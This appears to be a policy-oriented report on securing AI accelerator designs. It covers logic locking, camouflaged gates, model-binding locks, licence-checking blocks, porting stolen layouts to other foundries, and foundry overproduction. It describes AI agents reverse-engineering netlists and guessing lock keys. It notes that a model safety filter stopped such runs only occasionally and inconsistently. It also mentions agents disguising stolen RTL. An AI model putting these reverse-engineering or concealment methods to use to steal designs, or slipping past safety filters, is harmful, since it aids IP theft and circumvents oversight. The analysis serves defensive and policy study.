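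Efe and colleagues used agents to rewrite a netlist as RTL piece by piece, without a specification. The agents met the standard for a successful recovery in 88 of 119 runs, compared with 7 of 152 when a model received the whole netlist at once. Where the netlist was cut mattered more than how small the pieces were. When standard partitioning software cut two of the circuits into pieces of similar size, the agents never succeeded, apparently because the cuts split functions. The team's own method keeps the logic for related registers together and splits a piece further only if it exceeds 600 gates.

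The recovered code also seems useful. Efe and colleagues asked a small model questions about one circuit's behaviour. It answered 44% correctly when given versions close to the netlist, 82% to 87% when given well-recovered RTL, and 79% when given the designer's own RTL with its names removed.

A rough calculation suggests that the price of running the models wouldn't stop a serious attacker from targeting an accelerator. Recovering the 20,794-gate subset of Intel's 80386 cost about $25 per run, or 0.12 cents per gate. At that rate, recovering 375 million gates, the most that one of Rubin's cores could contain, would cost about $450,000. It would cost less if the agents rewrote each repeated circuit only once.

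Reliability and assembly are harder to scale. The largest circuit that the final version of the system recovered had 4,909 gates, and it succeeded in only one of four runs. Two of the models also failed every time on a circuit with 111 gates, which GPT-6.1-sol recovered in all three attempts. Better models will probably remove some of these failures, but someone will still have to put the pieces together and check the whole. The formal proof shows only that the RTL matches the netlist, so any imaging mistakes in the netlist would carry over to the RTL. However, readable code makes some of these mistakes easier to spot, such as a misread gate in one of several hundred otherwise identical multipliers.

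AI companies can refuse such work, but so far this has been a weak obstacle. OpenAI's safety filter stopped GPT-6.1-sol in 7 of 44 runs on the fault-finding tasks, and nothing stopped the DeepSeek model. The OpenAI filter sometimes blocked one run and allowed another with identical instructions.

The models can also guess the keys of simple locks. Efe and colleagues locked three circuits with XOR and XNOR gates, using keys of 8 and 16 bits. GPT-6.1-sol gave the correct key in 69 of 120 replies, whereas a random guess at a 16-bit key has a 1 in 65,536 chance of being right. An attacker with a working chip could check which replies are correct, or probe the chip for its stored key.

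Li, in *Hardware IP Protection & Reliability Solutions in a Fully Transparent World*, proposes a defence for a chip whose netlist and stored secrets an attacker already has. It protects state machines, which step a circuit through a sequence of states. The designer scrambles the logic for each state with a different key, and the chip computes each key as it runs:

next key = rotate(current key) XOR state

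The chip always reaches a state with the right key because it has passed through the earlier states. An analyst who wants to understand the fortieth state must first work out the path that leads there, because looking at its gates isn't enough. On six small state machines, the scheme increased area by an average of 21%, power by 14% and delay by 22%. It might slow down someone trying to understand a scheduler, though AI agents are good at running simulations from the beginning. It doesn't protect against exact copying, because a copy would compute the same keys.

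### Camouflaged gates

Camouflaging targets the earlier step of identifying the gates. The usual method relies on contacts, the small metal plugs that join transistors to the wiring above. A dummy contact looks real from above but has a gap in it. A designer can make the same layout work as a NAND, NOR or XOR gate by choosing which contacts are real.

According to Knechtel and colleagues, a disguised gate of this kind uses 5.5 times as much power as an ordinary NAND gate, takes up four times the area and is 1.6 times slower. If other gates have similar overheads, disguising 5% of a block's gates would increase its area by about 15% and its power by about 22%. A version that the designer can reconfigure after manufacture uses 9.2 times the power and 7.3 times the area. Designers therefore disguise only selected gates, which makes the attacker's job easier.

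A buyer can use the SAT attack to work out what these disguised gates do, by treating each gate's unknown function as part of a key. The table shows what a single disguised gate would output.

| Inputs | NAND | NOR | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 01 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 11 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If a disguised gate could be an XOR, NAND or NOR, an output of 1 for the inputs 00 rules out XOR, and the inputs 01 then distinguish NAND from NOR. In a real circuit the attacker can't set a buried gate's inputs directly, so the solver looks for inputs to the whole circuit that have the same effect. Earlier attacks resolved 256 disguised gates, which would have 3^256, or about 10^122, possible combinations if each gate had three possible functions. Designers responded with camouflage that, like point-function locks, lets each query rule out very few combinations. Researchers have broken two of the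 main schemes that work this way.

An attacker who can buy one chip to grind up can usually buy another to query, so it is hard to deny them a working chip. Camouflage works better when the attacker doesn't have one. Efe and colleagues gave false labels to the cell types in a 43-gate circuit, and 379 interpretations of the circuit were still possible after testing in simulation. They compared RTL from nine of these interpretations. The true one gave the shortest code, but only by about as much as the code length varied between repeated runs.

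Attackers can also use a scanning electron microscope to tell real contacts from dummy ones, because the two collect different amounts of charge. Another kind of camouflage varies the dopants, the impurities that determine the voltage at which a transistor switches on. Ordinary etching and optical imaging don't reveal this, but Knechtel and colleagues expect that charge measurements eventually will. A third method disguises the wiring by making real vias from magnesium and dummy ones from magnesium oxide. Magnesium oxidises quickly once someone opens the chip, so the two become hard to tell apart.

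These disguises hide nothing from the foundry that makes the disguised parts, because its files must show which contacts need a gap or which transistors need a different dose of dopant. Most schemes also require the foundry to change its process for making transistors. With camouflaged wiring, the designer can keep the secret from the foundry that makes the transistors by having a second, trusted foundry add the vias, but this requires splitting the chip's fabrication.

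## Locks built into AI accelerators

Most of the locks described so far could go into any kind of chip. Researchers have also designed locks specifically for AI accelerators. Some protect the chip's design, some protect an AI model that runs on the chip, and others control who may use the chip. The table shows how these differences affect a foundry that has made surplus chips.

| What the lock protects | What the chip needs | What a surplus chip does without it |
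|---|---|---|
| The chip's design | A secret key | Makes errors, which may be rare |
| An AI model | A secret key | Runs everything except locked models |
| Permission to use the chip | A recent licence | Stops working |

### Tying a model to a chip

*LLA* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a lock for generative AI models, such as language models. The paper appeared in March in the proceedings of AAAI, an AI conference. A company that lets customers run its model on their own computers would give them an altered copy of the model's parameters, the numbers it learned in training. That copy works properly only on an accelerator that holds the right key, so the accelerator serves as a licence for the model.

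A language model passes its data through a stack of blocks. Part of each block calculates thousands of intermediate values, multiplies them by weights and adds up the results. LLA changes the order of some of the weights in one block, and the accelerator rearranges the intermediate values to match. Suppose the values are 9, 1 and 2 and their weights are 5, 1 and 0. The correct result is

9 × 5 + 1 × 1 + 2 × 0 = 46

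The company distributes the weights in the order 0, 5, 1. An accelerator with the key rearranges the values to 2, 9, 1 and still gets 46. One without the key calculates

9 × 0 + 1 × 5 + 2 × 1 = 7

Small networks of switches at the output of the chip's multiplier array rearrange the values. In the standard setting, each network handles 16 values and has 56 key bits, each of which determines whether one switch swaps two signals. A 7,168-bit key therefore covers 2,048 values.

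Large models tolerate a lot of random damage, so it matters which values a lock protects. Li and colleagues cite earlier work in which removing a quarter of a 13-billion-parameter model's layers reduced its performance only slightly. But a few unusually large values, called outliers, have a disproportionate effect, and LLA protects the intermediate values that contribute most to them. An attacker could try to restore only the few most important protected values. To counter this, LLA first mixes the protected values together, which makes them similarly important and harder to solve for separately.

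This mixing accounts for most of the extra arithmetic, which the researchers put at less than 0.1% for 7,168 key bits. A rough calculation gives a consistent figure of about 0.05%. Mixing 2,048 values by ordinary matrix multiplication takes about 4.2 million multiplications per token (a word or part of a word), compared with roughly eight billion for a model with eight billion parameters. These figures don't include the silicon area or power that the switches need.

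The researchers tested LLA on four language models with four to eight billion parameters. With a wrong key, LLA made all four unusable, while an older lock that flips the signs of selected values usually degraded them only slightly. The best attack returned at most 86% of the protected values to their places when there were 256, and at most 38% when there were 8,192. When the researchers changed LLA to flip signs instead of shuffling values, the attack recovered the whole key for one model. Each attack ran for up to two hours on a workstation with one graphics card, and someone trying to steal a valuable model could use far more time and hardware.

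LLA's threat model assumes that users, cloud companies and network operators may collude, and that they have all the altered parameters, a working copy of the model to query and some of its training data. It also assumes that they can't read the key from the chip or run an unauthorised model on it. Engels and colleagues' argument about probing undermines the assumption about the key when the attacker is a foundry. The assumption about unauthorised models is a poor fit for general-purpose accelerators, which customers buy to run models of their own choosing. LLA also acknowledges that an attacker with enough computing power could train a replacement for the whole protected block without the key.

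The foundry receives the chip's complete layout, including the switches, so LLA does not hide the design. For ordinary models, the switches leave the values in their original order, so a surplus chip without a key could still train and run any unlocked model. LLA therefore protects the company that trained the model much more than the company that designed the chip.

Other model locks have the same limitation. *Deep-Lock* (2020) describes using parts of the AES cipher to lock image-recognition models. With wrong keys, its three test models did no better than random guessing, though the largest had only 1.25 million parameters. *Older and Wiser* (2024) describes deliberately ageing the circuits of authorised chips and adjusting a model to suit them. On other chips, the model's accuracy fell to about 10%, no better than guessing.

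### How much damage a wrong key does

Because neural networks tolerate small arithmetic errors, a surplus accelerator may still be useful with a wrong key.

In *Exploiting Logic Locking for a Neural Trojan Attack on Machine Learning Accelerators*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023) simulated three image-recognition accelerators, each with one locked hardware neuron (a circuit that computes one unit of the network). They searched for wrong keys that would make an accelerator misidentify one chosen category of images but still recognise the others. In the largest network, accuracy fell by an average of 74 percentage points for the chosen category and only 1.7 points for the rest. A pirate who can choose among wrong keys may therefore be able to sell chips that work almost normally, and buyers may not notice the sabotage.

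These networks were tiny by today's standards. A real accelerator also reuses each arithmetic circuit for many neurons, so one locked circuit would affect more of the model. Xu and colleagues assigned up to five neurons to the locked circuit, and the results for the largest network barely changed. A frontier model, however, would run far more neurons on each circuit.

Training is a harder test than image recognition, and the closest evidence comes from experiments with faulty hardware. In *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026) flipped individual bits in the inputs to matrix multiplications while training a language model with 60 million parameters. The inputs were 16-bit numbers, each with a sign bit, eight exponent bits that set its rough size, and seven bits for its remaining digits.

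| Bit flipped | Change in the number | Effect on training |
|---|---|---|
| Sign or remaining digits | Wrong sign, or wrong by up to about half | None noticeable |
| Lowest three exponent bits | 2, 4 or 16 times too large or small | None noticeable |
| Next two exponent bits | 256 or 65,536 times too large or small | More prediction errors |
| Top three exponent bits | At least four billion times too large or small | Invalid numbers |

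The faults affected only a small part of the chip during one in ten training steps. A wrong key that corrupted every multiplier all the time would probably do more damage.

In *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025) trained models on 15 machines with real faults, which had failed a cloud provider's tests because they sometimes calculated incorrectly. On the worst machine, an average of 2.9% of the values produced by one type of layer were wrong. In a separate test, the errors in the gradients (the signals used to adjust a model's parameters) never exceeded 5.1% of the gradients' overall size. Models trained from scratch on the faulty machines learned almost exactly as well as one trained on a healthy machine, though their parameters gradually diverged from that model's.

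But the damage was occasionally severe. When Ma and colleagues trained an existing model further on one of the faulty machines, the model's accuracy on a set of reading questions fell to zero, compared with 91% on a healthy machine. Prediction errors had spiked near the end of training, leaving the model no time to recover. Other machines caused similar spikes earlier in training, and those models recovered.

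A wrong key also causes the same errors every time, unlike an intermittent fault. These errors might accumulate, but a model trained from scratch on a locked chip might learn to compensate for them. The experiments with faulty hardware didn't test this.

A designer can choose errors that are harder for a neural network to tolerate. Liu and colleagues, who developed Strong Anti-SAT, corrupted every calculation that used one weight value, measured how much accuracy the network lost, and then repeated this for other values. Their smallest and largest image networks had similar distributions of weights, so locking the same values could reduce the accuracy of both. The designer could also lock the exponent calculations or the chip's control circuits, or make an unauthorised chip stop altogether.

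### Thousands of licence checks

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) explains how a chip could require a digital licence. The licence permits a set amount of computation, a meter on the chip tracks usage, and the chip slows down or stops when the allowance runs out. Intel's On Demand scheme, a commercial precedent, requires customers to buy licences to unlock certain chip functions.

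*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes spreading thousands of small security blocks throughout an accelerator, because a single licence check would give attackers just one target. Each block does a simple but essential job, such as adding numbers or routing data, and works only while it has a usage allowance.

1. When the chip powers on, every block's allowance is zero. Each block generates a random 128-bit number.
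2. The chip's owner sends these numbers to an authoriser, such as a regulator.
3. The authoriser uses a private key to sign a licence for each number.
4. Each block checks the signature with a public key built into its circuits. If the licence is genuine and matches the block's random number, the block adds to its allowance.
5. The allowance falls by one with every operation the block performs. At zero, the block stops.

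The chip stops by default because nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a smuggled chip that has no internet connection.

The random number prevents an owner from using an old licence again. Suppose a million chips have 10,000 blocks each, and every block receives two licences a day for five years. That makes about 3.65 × 10^13 licences. The chance that a new random number matches any of the old ones is about

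3.65 × 10^13 ÷ 2^128 ≈ 10^−25

The blocks would take up little space. Most of each one is a circuit for checking signatures, which needs about 9,000 gates, and Petrie allows 40,000 transistors for the whole block. For 10,000 blocks on NVIDIA's H100, which has 80 billion transistors, the share is

10,000 × 40,000 ÷ 80,000,000,000 = 0.5%

On Rubin, it would be about 0.12%. These figures don't include the work of fitting the blocks into the layout without slowing the chip, which Petrie expects to complicate physical design.

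The main version stores no secret on the chip. Someone who images a block can learn the public key, which can check licences but not create them. This avoids a major weakness of logic locking, where reading the key from one working chip may unlock all the others. Petrie also suggests adding some blocks of different types in case someone breaks the signature algorithm. Some of these would store secrets, which should differ from block to block so that reading one doesn't reveal the rest.

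Attackers might try to disrupt the checks, alter the circuits or steal the signing key. Having thousands of blocks helps against attacks that must succeed on each block separately. If an attacker could disable any one block with a 99.9% chance of success, and the attempts were independent, the chance of disabling all 10,000 would be

0.999^10,000 ≈ 0.005%

But a design flaw shared by all the blocks could defeat them together, which is another reason to use several types.

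The scheme could also cause trouble for legitimate users. A faulty block could stop a chip whose owner has a valid licence. Data centres that stay offline for security would have to send out the random numbers, and some operators might worry that other data could leak with them. Petrie estimates the output at about 10 kilobytes, although 10,000 separate 128-bit numbers would take up 160 kilobytes. Licences that last several days would give operators time to restore a broken connection or carry the data by hand.

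### Sharing control of the signing key

Anyone who stole the signing key could license every chip that accepts it, and destroying all copies of the key would eventually shut those chips down. Petrie therefore suggests keeping backups in several places, using different keys for different batches of chips, and requiring a quorum of independent parties to approve licences. The key holders could include regulators or countries that have signed an international agreement.

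One way to create a quorum is to split the private key into shares. Suppose three parties want to share the number 7 so that any two can recover it. They can use the line

y = 7 + 3x

and each take one point on it: y = 10 at x = 1, y = 13 at x = 2 and y = 16 at x = 3. Any two points determine the line and therefore its starting value, 7. One point isn't enough, because lines with any starting value can pass through it. Real systems use much larger numbers and a form of arithmetic in which a single share reveals nothing. With threshold signatures, the parties can sign a licence together without ever assembling the key, and the chip still checks only one signature.

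The size of the quorum determines how many parties it takes to misuse the system or block it. If any three of five parties can sign, three must collude to issue improper licences, and three must refuse to block proper ones. If all five must sign, improper licences become much harder to issue, but any one party can shut down everyone's chips by refusing. O'Gara and colleagues list licensing by several parties as an open research question.

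### What a licence can't protect

Petrie's blocks restrict the use of finished chips but don't hide the design from the foundry or from anyone who steals the layout.

The blocks would make simple overproduction less useful, because surplus chips made from the original masks would need licences too. However, the authoriser would have to count the licences it issued, because in the main version the random numbers don't identify the chip they come from. If it issued more licences than the registered chips needed, it could end up licensing surplus chips.

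A party with the full design and access to a suitable foundry could make a version of the chip without the blocks. Including thousands of blocks does little to prevent this, because someone editing the design can change one type of block and apply the change to every copy, whereas someone altering a finished chip has to deal with each block separately.

Petrie recommends checking the final design and taking apart a sample of the manufactured chips. This could reveal whether a foundry had tampered with the chips it delivered, but inspectors can't sample chips they don't know exist.

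### Adoption by late 2026

No vendor is publicly known to have adopted LLA or Petrie's blocks. According to *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026), offline licensing doesn't exist on current hardware, and existing chips would need suitable firmware to support it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites an assessment that found no working prototypes of on-chip governance mechanisms. However, the H100 already has counters for arithmetic operations and memory traffic, which could serve as meters if designers added limits set by a licence.

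In August 2025, NVIDIA wrote in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* that its GPUs "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors".

NVIDIA has been more willing to track chips. TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling* described optional software that estimates a chip's location from communication delays with NVIDIA's servers. On 30 November 2026, NVIDIA said it would require some overseas cloud providers to use its tracking tool, Fleet Intelligence, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. The tool covers more than 100,000 GPUs, a small fraction of the millions that NVIDIA supplies each year.

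The proposed US Chip Security Act would require chipmakers to track advanced AI chips and report suspected diversion, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. It would not let anyone disable a diverted chip. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, plans to propose a stricter one next year that would require each advanced processor to check its licence before operating, as Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026) reported. Even if Congress passed the stricter bill quickly, new chips take years to design and manufacture, and older chips without the check would remain in use for years after that.

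## From stolen design files to working chips

Suppose a thief has the complete design files for a frontier accelerator, with no lock, blank module or missing wire. How soon the thief could make chips, and how good they would be, depends on which files were stolen and which factory the thief can use.

### Moving a layout to another foundry

TSMC could make chips from a stolen TSMC layout with almost no changes. Any other foundry would need a new layout, because no single scaling factor converts one process's layouts into another's. Ahmad and Wagner (2026), in *Is SMIC N+3’s Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A’s?*, cut open two phone chips, one of them made on TSMC's N6 process. The other, designed by the Chinese company Huawei, was made on N+3, the most advanced process at SMIC, China's largest foundry. Both processes fit roughly 110 million transistors into a square millimetre, but their dimensions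 differ.

| Spacing or height, in nanometres | TSMC N6 | SMIC N+3 |
|---|---|---|
| Height of a standard cell | 240 | 228 |
| Transistor gates | 57 | 57 |
| M0 wires (inside cells, below M1) | 40 | 32.5 |
| M1 wires | 57 | 38 |
| M2 wires | 40 | 40 |
| M3 wires | 40 | 44 |

Anyone moving a copied chip design from N6 to N+3 would have to pack the M1 wires a third closer together, spread the M3 wires further apart, and do a lot of work beyond the wiring.

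Standard cells are the easiest part, because software can replace each one with its equivalent from the new foundry's library. But the library may lack a good match. N6 offers both compact cells and larger, faster ones, while Ahmad and Wagner found only one kind in Huawei's chip. On-chip memory has its own libraries and drawing rules, and a replacement block will have a different size and speed, so the circuitry around it has to move.

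Analogue circuits take the most specialised work. They generate the clock signal and send signals to the memory stacks and other chips, and they depend on exact voltages and currents rather than on 0s and 1s. The copier has to redesign them for the new process or find a supplier that has already done so.

Timing also changes. Suppose the clock ticks every 500 picoseconds (2 GHz) and the slowest path between two registers takes 480. If the new process is 25% slower, the path takes

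480 × 1.25 = 600 picoseconds

The copier can slow the whole chip to 1.67 GHz or split the path with an extra register. The extra register delays the result by one clock cycle, so every circuit that uses it has to wait. Other signals may now arrive too early, which a slower clock doesn't fix.

The power wiring also needs a new design, since different transistors draw different currents. This redesign will become harder with chips such as NVIDIA's Feynman, which is expected to receive power through the back of the die. SMIC has no process for backside power, so anyone copying such a chip there would have to fit the power wires among the signal wires.

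The copied chip would also be much larger. The H100, made on a process in TSMC's 5-nanometre family, has 98 million transistors per square millimetre. That is 71% of the 138 million that Ahmad and Wagner give for N5, the standard process in that family, because real chips never reach the theoretical density. At the same ratio, N+3 would fit about 81 million. Rubin would then need

336 billion ÷ 81 million ≈ 4,150 square millimetres

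or more than five dies of 800 square millimetres, compared with the two it has now. Even the H100 would grow to about 990 square millimetres, and a lithography machine can expose only about 858 in one shot. The copier would have to cut dies apart and design new links between the pieces, or make a smaller chip with fewer cores. Huawei seems to have made the second choice with its own phone chips. Its last flagship on TSMC's N5 had three AI cores, and the ones it then made at SMIC had two, probably to save area.

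### What the source code saves

RTL carries over to a different foundry much better than a layout does. *China AI & Semiconductors Rise* (Patel, Ahmad and Xie, 2023) compared a small Arm processor core in a Huawei chip made by SMIC with the same core in a Qualcomm chip made by Samsung, and found that the two had about the same performance and power use. A thief with the RTL might also have the simulation environment and tests, which would show whether a change had broken anything. Tuning is the main thing lost. For example, engineers decide how much work the chip does in each clock cycle based on how fast the original transistors are.

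The consultancy International Business Strategies has estimated that designing a new 5-nanometre chip costs about $540 million, including software and prototypes. If stolen RTL halved that, the design would still cost about $270 million. An accelerator the size of Rubin would probably cost several times as much, but a government could still afford it. The memory-packaging plant that the Chinese company CXMT is building in Shanghai will cost at least $2.5 billion, according to Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* (2026).

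Huawei's history gives a rough idea of how long this takes. It lost access to TSMC in late 2020 and shipped its first flagship phone chip from SMIC in late 2023, although SMIC had been making 7-nanometre chips since July 2021. Huawei owned its RTL and employed the people who wrote it. It spent some of those three years improving the design and waiting for SMIC's process to mature, so the move to SMIC itself presumably took less time. A thief would need extra time to learn unfamiliar code. Two to three years from theft to volume production seems a reasonable guess for a large, experienced team with the RTL. A team with only a netlist would probably take longer. Someone who stole Rubin's RTL today might therefore have chips between late 2028 and late 2029, when Feynman should already be on sale.

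### What the files leave out

Making chips from stolen design files also requires the foundry's recipe and machines. Export controls have kept extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines out of China, so the Chinese foundry SMIC uses older machines that can't print its finest wires directly. It prints a coarser pattern, then coats and etches the wafer until each printed line has become two or four. Every extra step adds cost and another chance of misalignment. In early 2025, a shortage of American machines for etching, depositing and inspecting material constrained SMIC more than lithography did, according to *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, a report by the US think tank CSIS.

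Nor do the files teach a foundry how to reduce defects. CSIS estimated that SMIC could fit 80 dies of Huawei's Ascend 910B accelerator on a wafer and that about 16 of them, or 20%, worked fully. If defects fall at random, the yield for a die of area A is

yield = e^(−D × A)

where D is the number of defects per square centimetre. The 910B's die measures 6.66 square centimetres, so a 20% yield implies a D of 0.24. A die as large as the H100's would then have a yield of about 14%. The Financial Times reported a yield of 40% for SMIC's AI chips, which CSIS's sources disputed. That figure implies a D of 0.14, and the larger die's yield would be about 33%. Stolen files would help a little here, because NVIDIA designs its chips with spare parts and fuses that let it switch off defective sections.

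Accelerators also need high-bandwidth memory, a stacked memory that no Chinese company could make in volume as of November, according to Tom's Hardware. In October, The Standard's *China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* reported that only 20% to 30% of CXMT's most advanced stacks were usable, compared with about 70% at SK Hynix. In tests, CXMT's stacks performed more like SK Hynix's previous generation. Packaging causes further losses. CSIS's industry sources said about a quarter of Huawei's Ascend 910C accelerators, which join two 910B dies with memory, failed during assembly.

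A chip also needs firmware (the low-level programs that run its internal controllers), drivers and libraries. An exact copy has an advantage over a new design because it could use NVIDIA's compiled software, including its CUDA programming platform. Huawei's equivalent, CANN, was much weaker in early 2025. According to CSIS's sources, the AI company DeepSeek tested CANN and expected it to take years to become a viable alternative. But a version of Rubin spread over five or six dies, with different memory, would need new firmware and drivers, and a thief who had only the chip's design files would have to write them without NVIDIA's source code.

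### How much a stolen design is worth

Many analysts think manufacturing limits China's AI chips more than design does, which would make secrecy about designs less important. Liang and Li (2026), in *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*, call SMIC's capacity the more immediate constraint. Another design wouldn't increase that capacity. Huawei also doesn't seem short of designs. In September it brought its Ascend 960DT forward to early 2027 and planned a new chip every year through 2029, as Ma (2026), in *China's chip push gains momentum as breakthroughs spread*, reported for the state-run Global Times.

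However, a shortage of wafers also makes a good design more valuable, because it gets more computation out of each one. DeepSeek reportedly found that the 910C delivered about 60% of an H100's performance when running models. The 910C uses 1,331 square millimetres of silicon and the H100 uses 814, so per square millimetre it delivers

0.6 × 814 ÷ 1,331 ≈ 37% as much

SMIC's 7-nanometre process fits about two-thirds as many transistors into the same area, judging by its cell dimensions. The remaining gap of about 1.8 times comes from everything else, including transistor speed, memory, software and design. Even a perfect design could therefore close at most part of that gap, though this would still be a substantial gain for a country that can't easily buy more machines.

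A stolen design should also become more valuable as China's factories improve. Patel and colleagues predicted in 2023 that Huawei and SMIC would have a true 5-nanometre chip in 2025 or 2026, with more than 130 million transistors per square millimetre. SMIC's N+3 process arrived on schedule but reached only 113 million. TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* also places it well behind TSMC's and Samsung's 5-nanometre processes. Ahmad and Wagner think SMIC's next process could match the density of TSMC's N5, at higher cost and probably after a longer wait. They also report that SMIC is licensing its two newest processes to another Chinese foundry group, Hua Hong, on the government's orders.

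Production figures for 2026 suggest that memory may now be the tightest limit. SMIC planned to process 50,000 7-nanometre wafers a month by the end of 2025. If it used them all for the 910C, CSIS's yields would give

50,000 × 16 ÷ 2 × 0.75 = 300,000 accelerators a month

Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, or about 95,000 a month, according to the research firm IDC's figures in Global Times' *Several Chinese chipmakers post upbeat Q3 earnings* (2026). SMIC has other customers, and may have missed its target. But a stolen compute die design wouldn't help Chinese AI chipmakers get advanced memory, and The Standard's sources also said they had struggled to get enough of it to increase output.

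Manufacturing is the stronger limit on how many accelerators China can make today, though a better design could improve each one. Today's production figures understate the value of secrecy, because a design stolen now would go into production in two or three years, probably in better factories. Secrecy also matters more for designs that suit the thief's factories. An older chip such as NVIDIA's A100, which TSMC made on a 7-nanometre process, would be much easier to move to SMIC than Rubin. SMIC's N+2 process is said to be a close copy of TSMC's original 7-nanometre process, according to heise online's *China further improves its 7-nanometer technology*.

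### When the foundry makes extra chips

None of this work would delay the original foundry, which already has the layout, the masks and a process that fits them. The designer can still make overproduction harder to hide.

Order records are the simplest check. Suppose a designer orders 1,000 wafers with 60 dies each. If the foundry has to hand over every die, including the faulty ones, it must account for 60,000, so it can't keep good dies by reporting a lower yield. It could still process 1,050 wafers and report 1,000. But SMIC's 7-nanometre process has more than 60 layers of lithography, according to Patel and colleagues, so an extra wafer made with it would appear more than 60 times in the machines' logs. An auditor could compare those logs with orders, deliveries and purchases of blank wafers. This would make it hard for a few employees to run a secret batch. It would be less effective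 against the foundry's management, or a government that controls the foundry, because they could falsify the logs or exclude the auditor.

Controlling the masks has a similar limitation. A contract can require the foundry to record each use of a mask and destroy the set when production ends. The designer could also have an independent custodian hold one essential mask between production runs. But the foundry also has the files it used to make the masks, so it could make another set.

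Activation keys work without relying on the foundry's records. If the designer counts activations, a surplus chip stays locked even when nobody knows it exists, although the attacks that Engels and colleagues described could still unlock it. The foundry would also have to buy memory stacks for its surplus chips, and a large unexplained order would be hard to hide.

### Huawei's dies from TSMC

A company can also get advanced chips by hiding its identity from a foundry, without stealing anything from the foundry. Huawei appears to have done this with its own design.

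In 2024 TechInsights took apart a Huawei Ascend 910B and found a die made by TSMC, which had stopped supplying Huawei in September 2020 because of US sanctions. TSMC then suspended shipments to Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer (Claims Journal, *TSMC Could Face $1B or More Fine From US Probe, Sources Say*, 2025). Two people familiar with the US investigation said the chip Sophgo had ordered matched the one in the 910B (The Japan Times, 2025). Huawei had reportedly given the chip's design to Sophgo, which passed it to TSMC (TechSpot).

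There is strong physical evidence that Huawei's chips contain TSMC dies. TechInsights later found them in several samples of the 910C too, along with parts from Samsung and SK Hynix, according to Bloomberg Government's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025). But a die's origin doesn't show who ordered it, and the account of Sophgo's role comes mainly from unnamed sources. Sophgo denied having any business relationship with Huawei. According to Taipei Times (2024), Huawei said it had made no chips through TSMC since the 2020 rules took effect and had "never launched the 910B chip". The US government put Sophgo on its trade blacklist in January 2025.

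The number of dies is less certain. Government officials told CSIS that TSMC had made more than two million, while TelecomLead's *TSMC faces $1 bn+ U.S. penalty over chip linked to Huawei* reports nearly three million. TSMC faced a possible penalty of $1 billion or more, but no settlement appears to have become public.

If the figure of two million working dies is right, SMIC would have needed 125,000 wafers to match the order, at 16 working dies per wafer. That is more than six months of its entire 7-nanometre output at the time. Huawei got the dies without learning TSMC's manufacturing process, and no lock or split layout could have prevented the order, because the design belonged to Huawei.

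The same method would suit someone with a stolen NVIDIA layout, which would already fit TSMC's process. But TSMC has the original and could compare new orders with it. In 2024 TSMC alerted the US authorities after receiving an order that resembled Huawei's processor (Li, *TSMC flags potential Huawei chip violation to US, raising export control concerns*). A thief could rearrange the layout to disguise it, but that would take more design work.

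The United States has since made foundries check their customers more carefully. Under a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, a foundry must presume that a logic chip made on a 14- or 16-nanometre process or better is a controlled AI chip if it meets certain transistor-count criteria, unless an approved designer attests otherwise. The Vanguard USA's *TSMC Reportedly Holds Shipments Under New BIS Chip Rule* (2026) reports that designers headquartered in certain countries can no longer overcome this presumption without authorisation. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers*, citing Nikkei Asia, reports that TSMC put several customers' shipments on hold while it checked them. These checks could stop a front company, but they don't address a foundry that makes surplus chips for itself.

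### Designing a rival chip with AI

Hiding a design is worth less if competitors can produce an equally good one quickly. If a new accelerator took four years to design from scratch and two years to adapt from stolen RTL, theft would save two years. AI tools could change both the design time and the adaptation time.

| Effect of AI tools | From scratch | From stolen RTL | Time saved by theft |
|---|---|---|---|
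| None | 4 years | 2 years | 2 years |
| Halve both | 2 years | 1 year | 1 year |
| Halve only new design | 2 years | 2 years | None |
| Halve only adaptation | 4 years | 1 year | 3 years |

The saving from stealing a design will probably shrink as AI tools improve. Stolen and original designs both require a new layout, new analogue circuits and prototypes, so a tool that speeds up these steps helps both. Theft mainly avoids writing and testing the RTL, which resembles the programming that AI agents already do well. But the agents can also explain stolen code and repair it after a move, and NVIDIA has already tested the choices in a stolen design on real chips and customers' programs. Choosing an architecture that will suit the AI models of three years from now may be harder to automate than writing the RTL for it.

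There is little public evidence on how much AI tools reduce the cost of a complete accelerator. The agents tested by Efe and colleagues and by Zhou and colleagues worked on circuits of at most about 20,000 gates, and mostly reconstructed or repaired existing designs. Chinese companies also need design software that can use the results. Huawei can't buy tools from Synopsys or Cadence because of the US trade blacklist, so it has built its own with Chinese partners. Ahmad and Wagner report that Peking University researchers recently developed a prototype tool for Huawei's planned stacked chips.

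AI tools could also help stolen designs spread. An expert quoted in *AI's chipmaking frontier may face patent infringement hurdles* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) warns that such tools could copy a design into thousands of chips before anyone notices. A thief could also have an agent rewrite stolen RTL so that it no longer resembled the original, making the theft harder to prove.

Cheaper design would do much less to relieve shortages of wafers and memory. It could make them worse, because more companies would have designs ready for the same factories. A foundry's process secrets would then be worth more relative to the designs it manufactures.

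## Insiders, collusion and inspection

A chip design may be easiest to steal from the company that created it. Locking, split fabrication and camouflaging hide a design from outsiders, but the designer's own computers hold all of it in readable form. Engineers need readable RTL to write, simulate and repair the circuits, and locking programs usually add their key gates only after synthesis, so the design has no lock for most of its years in development.

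A single leak can defeat a measure that would otherwise have worked.

| What leaks | What it defeats |
|---|---|
| Unlocked RTL or netlist | Every measure that hides the design |
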